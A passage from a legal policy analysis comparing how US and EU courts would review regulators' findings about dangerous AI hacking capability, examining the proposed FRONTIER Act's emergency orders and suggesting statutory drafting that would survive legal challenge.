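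In these cases the judges found that the experts had overlooked or assumed an input that affected the result. They did not choose between rival scientific theories. A hacking test could contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose the Commission accepts a score as realistic only if an attacker could get the same result for at most $1,000 per task. Its experts calculate $900 by counting only the successful attempts, but the true cost, including failed attempts, is $2,500. A court could annul a designation based on that score without judging how dangerous the model is.

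The developer would have a harder case if it merely preferred a different benchmark. The analogy is also imperfect because the chemicals law required officials to judge whether a substance has a particular hazard, while Annex XIII tells the Commission to weigh seven criteria. An error about one of them might not change the result, as happened in ByteDance's case. The developer's case would be stronger if the Commission had relied mainly on the test.

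### The 52% model in both systems

The table compares ordinary review of a US agency's capability finding with review of a Commission designation.

| Point | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the law | The judge decides, but the statute may let the agency define a term | The judge decides, but the Act lets the Commission change thresholds by delegated act |
| Technical finding | Arbitrary-and-capricious review or substantial evidence | Manifest error of assessment |
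| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the finding is unlawful, and the agency needs support in its record | Above 10²⁵ operations, the developer must rebut the presumption. For an Annex XIII designation, the Commission must first establish the grounds |
| Reasons | The court considers only those the agency gave at the time | The decision must contain them, and the developer can comment on a draft before the Commission rejects a rebuttal |
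| Interim relief | Possible, and fairly common against new rules | Possible, but difficult to get |
| Remedy | Vacatur, or return to the agency with the decision still in force | Annulment, sometimes with the effects kept in place for a time |

US and EU courts' tests for reviewing technical findings differ less than their names suggest. The aluminum companies in *Columbia Falls* and the pigment companies in the titanium dioxide case won with much the same argument, that the regulator had relied on a test or calculation that did not match real conditions. The developer of the 52% model should therefore look for the same kind of flaw in either system, such as leaked answers or an unrealistic testing budget.

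The burden of proof makes a bigger difference. Under the hypothetical American statute, the agency has to show that a score of 52% is linked to danger. In the EU, if the developer used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, the Commission can rely on the presumption, and the developer has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the score could be off by seven points either way, the uncertainty hurts whichever side needs the score to prove its case. Below 10²⁵ operations, the presumption doesn't apply and the Commission has to justify the designation under Annex XIII.

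The two-point margin would also matter less in the EU's courts. The Commission has no 50% threshold, so it would compare the model with its leading competitors. A score of 52% would support a designation if those competitors scored 55%, but would help the developer argue against one if they scored 90%.

Under EU procedure, the Commission has to disclose its reasoning before it rejects a developer's rebuttal, so the developer can correct a technical mistake without going to court. Anthropic did not have this opportunity when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. The D.C. Circuit required something similar for the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, but only after Hesai sued.

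American courts are more willing than the EU's to suspend a decision while a case continues, as they often did in the challenges to new federal rules that Craig counted. To get a suspension in the EU, a company must show an apparently arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the court then weighs the public interest. Financial loss rarely qualifies, because money can usually repair it. ByteDance's request to suspend its gatekeeper designation failed in February 2024. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of advertisements, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order six months later, mainly because a delay of perhaps several years would undermine the law's aims.

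The court's role changes when the Commission fines an AI developer, because the judges can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the United States, a developer facing a penalty might instead get a jury trial.

The Commission also benefits from the time a case takes. Zalando waited more than two years for its judgment, while ByteDance got one about ten months after its designation under a faster procedure. The developer of the 52% model might have replaced the model before a judgment, and could have asked the Commission for a reassessment after six months.

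When the General Court annuls an EU regulation, the annulment takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal. The titanium dioxide classification therefore stayed in force for more than two and a half years after the companies won. If the Commission set a 50% line by delegated regulation and the General Court annulled it, developers might still have to comply with it until any appeal was over.

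## How could a statute make capability findings survive a challenge?

Congress can do more than an agency to help a capability finding survive in court, because it writes both the agency's powers and the rules for suing over them. The most detailed example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. The bill would do fairly well at protecting emergency orders that target a single model, but it would leave the agency's general rules open to lawsuits for many years and would not clearly let any official set a capability threshold.

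The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more revenue and AI spending. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules. As under the state laws, large developers would publish safety frameworks containing their own capability thresholds. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, and might try to use that power to impose the 50% line on every large developer. A developer would answer that the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", and that the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as narrow.

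### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) lets the under secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them or replace compute with a test of ability. If developers learned to build dangerous hacking models with 10²⁵ operations, the law, including its emergency powers, would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

This one-way power makes lawsuits less likely. Raising a threshold never gives a developer new duties, so the companies best able to fund a lawsuit would usually welcome the change. A state or a safety group might object, but it would have to show that the increase injured it. Developers would be more likely to challenge a refusal to raise a threshold, since the under secretary must review the thresholds every two years and publish reasons. Courts defer heavily to such refusals, although in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007)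 the Supreme Court rejected one because the agency's reasons had little to do with the statute.

The test for choosing the new figure is harder to defend. It must be the level that the under secretary determines is "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. "Determines" gives the under secretary some discretion, but "best" lets a challenger compare the chosen figure with every other possible one. Suppose 40 models exceed 10²⁶ operations and 10 of them are dangerous. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ would exempt 18 harmless models and two dangerous ones. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh the two kinds of error, so a challenger could attack either figure. Changing "best calculated" to "reasonably calculated" would make the test easier to satisfy.

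The sponsors' text of July 22 also contains a drafting error. Section 3(f) cites the definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l)", but they are numbered. The letters match the numbers in order, so L, the twelfth letter, corresponds to definition 12, "frontier model". A judge would almost certainly read the references that way, but correcting them has no drawback and would deprive developers of an argument.

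### What an emergency finding must contain

Section 8 lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

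Constitutional and major questions challenges would be fairly weak because Congress would name the harm and expressly grant the power to stop a model. The definition of "imminent" also helps the government, since it requires a present or impending risk, not an impending disaster. But the 52% score would not support an order by itself. The secretary would need evidence that the model could do damage on that scale, for example from tests on realistic copies of hospital or power networks.

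One ambiguity in the bill could revive the argument Anthropic made in June, that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. The listed incidents include a model giving help with a cyber weapon when that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help is publicly available if a rival's public model also provides it. The government would cite a separate exclusion for information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that rival models don't count as public sources. The government's reading seems better, but a judge would decide independently because the bill doesn't let the secretary define these terms.

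The finding must include its factual basis and principal reasons. Officials therefore have to prepare their defense before anyone sues, and the developer can see exactly what to attack.

If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A court would be more likely to trust a method that officials chose before they knew which model they would test. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish methods, and a secretary who publishes none doesn't have to prepare an assessment. Congress could remove this incentive not to publish by setting a deadline for publication.

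The developer can request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, whereas in ordinary court review the challenger must show that the agency was wrong. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

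The secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order. This goes further than the disclosure in *Hesai*, which covered only unclassified evidence, and it could cause problems if the finding rests on a classified benchmark. The bill allows a classified annex in reports to Congress but has no similar provision for the hearing.

### Up to 45 days without a court

The table shows the slowest timetable the bill allows.

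| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect, and only after ruling on any request for a hearing. If the secretary misses a deadline, the restriction ends, and the secretary can issue a new provisional order only if the facts are materially different.

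No court may review a provisional order until there is a final one, except for claims that section 8 or the secretary's structure or authority under the law is unconstitutional. That prevents a quick injunction against an urgent order. It also means a secretary could stop a product launch for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. The June export restriction lasted only 18 days. The exception for constitutional claims doesn't clearly cover a claim that officials used a valid power to punish a company for its opinions, although courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims completely.

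The closest precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned a law that lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The law barred judicial review of temporary bans. The Supreme Court upheld the law, noting that a defendant could still challenge a ban when prosecuted under it. A developer that defied a provisional order would claim the same right. The risk would be large, because violations can cost $10 million a day and willful ones can bring up to 10 years in prison.

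The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. This restriction would prevent a split between courts like the one over Anthropic's two supply-chain designations. But no court elsewhere could expose a mistake by reaching a different conclusion.

Under the bill, the trial court may set aside, limit or pause a final order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The APA uses the same terms, and the judge would still interpret the statute independently. Judges normally pause an order when the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer serious harm, but the bill, read literally, requires them to decide the case first. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but the order might still expire before the ruling. The secretary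 can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

If the government sues over a violation, the developer can't dispute the final order's validity again. After *McLaughlin*, Congress has to include such a bar expressly, and this bill does. The Supreme Court upheld a similar bar in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), where sellers could contest wartime price controls only through a special procedure with a short deadline. In a 1978 case, Justice Lewis Powell doubted that *Yakus* applied outside wartime. Section 8 is easier to defend than a bar on challenging general rules, because the developer would have received the order personally and had a chance to contest it.

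Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter issued on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials could still argue that a letter had another purpose, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, and a court might then have to decide the real reason.

### Rules that stay open to lawsuits

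The bill doesn't include any special review procedure for the under secretary's regulations. Developers could challenge them in any federal trial court with jurisdiction, and the right to sue could last for decades.

The reason is *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), which the Supreme Court decided three days after Loper Bright. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 had challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The general deadline for suing the federal government is six years. The Court held, six to three, that in a challenge under the APA this period starts when the rule injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. If the under secretary issued a rule in 2027 and it first injured a developer in 2033, the developer could sue until 2039.

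Congress can set a shorter deadline for challenges, starting when the agency publishes the rule. The Clean Air Act gives challengers 60 days, sends disputes over national rules to the D.C. Circuit, and stops companies from raising objections in an enforcement case that they could have raised earlier. With similar provisions for AI thresholds, regulators and developers would know within about a year or two whether a threshold was valid.

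A company that did not exist during those 60 days could not sue directly. It could ask the agency to change the rule and sue if the agency refused, but that claim would be weaker. The Clean Air Act also allows a later challenge if new grounds arise, and an AI statute would need the same exception. If answers to the hacking tasks leaked a year after the agency adopted the 50% line, a strict deadline would bar challenges to the threshold just as good evidence against it appeared.

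### Writing the science into the statute

A statute that expressly lets the agency define "dangerous cyber capability" would settle most disputes about the term's meaning. The overtime cases suggest that a court would still check whether the agency's proxy covers roughly the same models as the statutory term. Congress could reduce the risk of a proxy failing that check by naming acceptable proxies, such as training compute and test scores, and letting the agency switch between them.

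Congress can also list the factors the agency must consider. The federal drug law lists eight for deciding whether to control a substance, including its potential for abuse and the state of scientific knowledge about it. A list makes the delegation easier to defend, since a judge can tell what Congress cared about. But each required factor also gives a developer another chance to argue that the agency overlooked something. A short list of required factors, plus others the agency may consider, would be safer.

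A default threshold in the statute protects against a gap when a court strikes down the agency's rule. Suppose Congress sets the threshold at a score of 50% on a particular test until the agency chooses another figure. If the agency later lowers it to 40% and loses in court, the 50% threshold applies again. Developers can't attack that figure as arbitrary, because Congress chose it. However, an old default could be badly out of date by then.

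Under a rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, an imprecise test doesn't settle a model's status by itself, because the developer can contest the result. Suppose a cautious test flags nine dangerous models and 18 harmless ones. If developers successfully rebut the presumption for 12 harmless models and, wrongly, for one dangerous model, eight of the 14 models still flagged are dangerous, and the dangerous share rises from a third to 57%. The law then restricts six harmless models instead of 18, but one additional dangerous model escapes restriction.

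Congress has broad power to create presumptions in civil law. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a presumption that a coal miner who had black lung disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years got the disease from mining. The Court required only a rational connection between the proven fact and the presumed one. An agency that created its own presumption would also have to justify it under the APA.

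A requirement meant to improve an agency's science can also give challengers grounds to overturn its decisions. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to use the best available, peer-reviewed science when it bases a decision on science. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), the industry relied on that requirement to persuade the D.C. Circuit to strike down the EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. The EPA had accepted that the best evidence pointed to a safe level above zero, but kept the goal at zero while it waited for more review.

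That clause would be harder to satisfy for AI models, because a journal can take longer to review a paper than developers take to replace a model. Congress could require outside review of the test method before the agency adopts it, but not a new review for every model. The 52% finding would then rest on a test that independent experts had examined, and the agency could still issue it within weeks.

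### Separating measurement from policy

The drug law also divides the decision between two departments. The attorney general decides whether to control a drug, but must first get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department. The health department's conclusions on those matters bind the attorney general, who can't control a drug if the health department recommends against it. In 2024, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the scientific findings stop being strictly binding once formal rulemaking begins, but still deserve significant deference.

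An AI statute could have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation determine what a model can do and leave the secretary to decide whether that ability justifies a restriction. This would make it harder to present a policy choice as a test result. A court could also see whether the Center or the secretary was responsible for a mistake. But some questions, such as the budget for a test, don't clearly belong to either of them.

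Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement. This keeps an elected president's appointee responsible for a drastic decision. But if the record showed that the under secretary had found little danger, the developer would use that disagreement as its main evidence.

Congress might give the decision to an expert commission whose members the president can't easily dismiss, but a drafter would be unwise to depend on that protection if the commission writes binding rules or blocks products. In 1935, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal without cause. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a commissioner whom President Trump fired in 2025, put that precedent in question, and the Court let the firing stand while it considered the case.

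*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) suggests a safer design. The case concerned a panel of volunteer medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover for free. A statute calls for the panel to be independent, but the Supreme Court upheld its members' appointments because the health secretary can remove them at will and can block their recommendations before they take effect. Congress could create a similar panel for AI, require its advice to be published and require the responsible secretary to explain any disagreement. The president could still replace the members, but could not hide advice they had already given.

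Experts also need money and staff to build a record that will survive in court. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. That draft authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and higher pay for technical specialists, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office. H.R. 9925 contains neither provision, although it would let the under secretary charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

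### Repairing a threshold instead of canceling it

A court that finds a flaw in a rule can send the rule back to the agency without vacating it, so the rule stays in force while the agency fixes the flaw. Since a 1993 case about nuclear licensing fees, the D.C. Circuit has decided whether to do this by weighing how serious the flaw is against how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. Some judges doubt that the APA allows courts to leave a flawed rule in force, because section 706 requires them to "set aside" unlawful action. Congress could settle that question in an AI statute.

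This remedy suits an agency that chose a defensible threshold but failed to answer one comment, but not an agency that had no authority to set a threshold, because more explanation can't give it that authority. The remedy is also unfair to a developer that has disproved a finding about its own model, since the restriction would continue after the developer had won.

An agency has little reason to hurry if its defective rule stays in force, and a developer has less reason to sue if winning brings no immediate relief. Limiting how long the rule can stay in force reduces both problems. The EU's General Court set such a limit when it annulled the Commission's platform fees but kept them in effect for up to 12 months. A shorter period would make sense for AI models, because 12 months could be longer than a model's commercial life.

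### Competing proposals in Congress

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The original July bill would block new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act do not preempt stronger state laws.

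Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

| Proposal | Control over models | Who evaluates them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders | Licensed private verifiers | In committee |
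| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Proposed by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Private verifiers | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards and power to block release | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| Senate leadership draft | Duty of care and power to block release | In dispute in September | Talks stalled |

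A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would put developers in a weaker position in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that gets an order overturned can release its model again. Under a licensing law, a developer that gets a refusal overturned usually wins only a new decision by the agency, and the model stays off the market in the meantime. The agency could also keep a model off the market by not deciding, so the law would need a deadline for decisions and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it.

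The SAFE AI Act would give the government its own test results, which would help it build a record. But the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so the first orders might come before the government had published standards to justify them. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Researchers have no settled unit for that growth, so the center would face the same measurement problems as with the 50% line, but with a concept that is even less definite.

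In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were drafting a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but that negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

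Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bipartisan House bill led by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

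### The invented statute, redrafted

A version of the invented statute that is more likely to survive might read:

1. "Dangerous cyber capability" means the ability, as the Secretary further defines it by regulation, to disable a defended network that provides essential services. It includes doing so without human help and enabling a person without expert training to do so. Safeguards count only if most attackers could not get around them.
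2. The Secretary may measure this ability by test scores, training compute or another reliable indicator, and may raise, lower or replace the threshold by regulation.
3. Until a regulation takes effect, or if a court cancels one, the threshold is half the tasks in the Department's 2027 test.
4. Before proposing a new threshold, the Secretary shall ask a panel of outside experts to review the test within 60 days, and shall explain any disagreement with the panel.
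5. The Secretary shall presume that a model at or above the threshold has the capability. The developer shall receive a draft finding and the evidence, and have 14 days to rebut the presumption. A representative with a security clearance may examine classified evidence.
6. In an emergency, the Secretary may restrict a model for up to 30 days before that exchange is complete. The developer may ask a court to suspend the restriction after 10 days.
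7. A challenge to a regulation must begin in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of publication, or within 60 days after new grounds arise. A developer may not raise in a penalty case an objection that it could have raised earlier.
8. If a court finds a repairable flaw in a regulation, it shall leave the regulation in force for up to 180 days. This does not apply if the Secretary lacked authority, or to a finding about one model.

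The developer of the 52% model could no longer argue that the agency had no power to use a percentage. It could still argue that the test was a poor guide to attacks on essential networks, and the panel's published review might support that argument. Because of the presumption, the narrow margin would hurt the developer more than the agency. If the developer showed that leaked answers had raised the model's score above the threshold, the agency would have to respond before issuing the finding, and a court could overturn the finding if the response was poor.

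A court would use the safeguards clause to resolve the dispute over a model that refuses hacking requests, but the parties would first have to argue about what "most attackers" can do. The phrases "reliable indicator" and "essential services" would also lead to lawsuits. Congress could replace these phrases with precise figures, but officials would then find it harder to adapt to new models and new kinds of attack.

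The emergency clause is a compromise that either side could reasonably reject. A mistaken or dishonest order could keep a model offline for 10 days before a judge could intervene. After that, a judge who misunderstood the evidence could lift a justified order and let the model back online.
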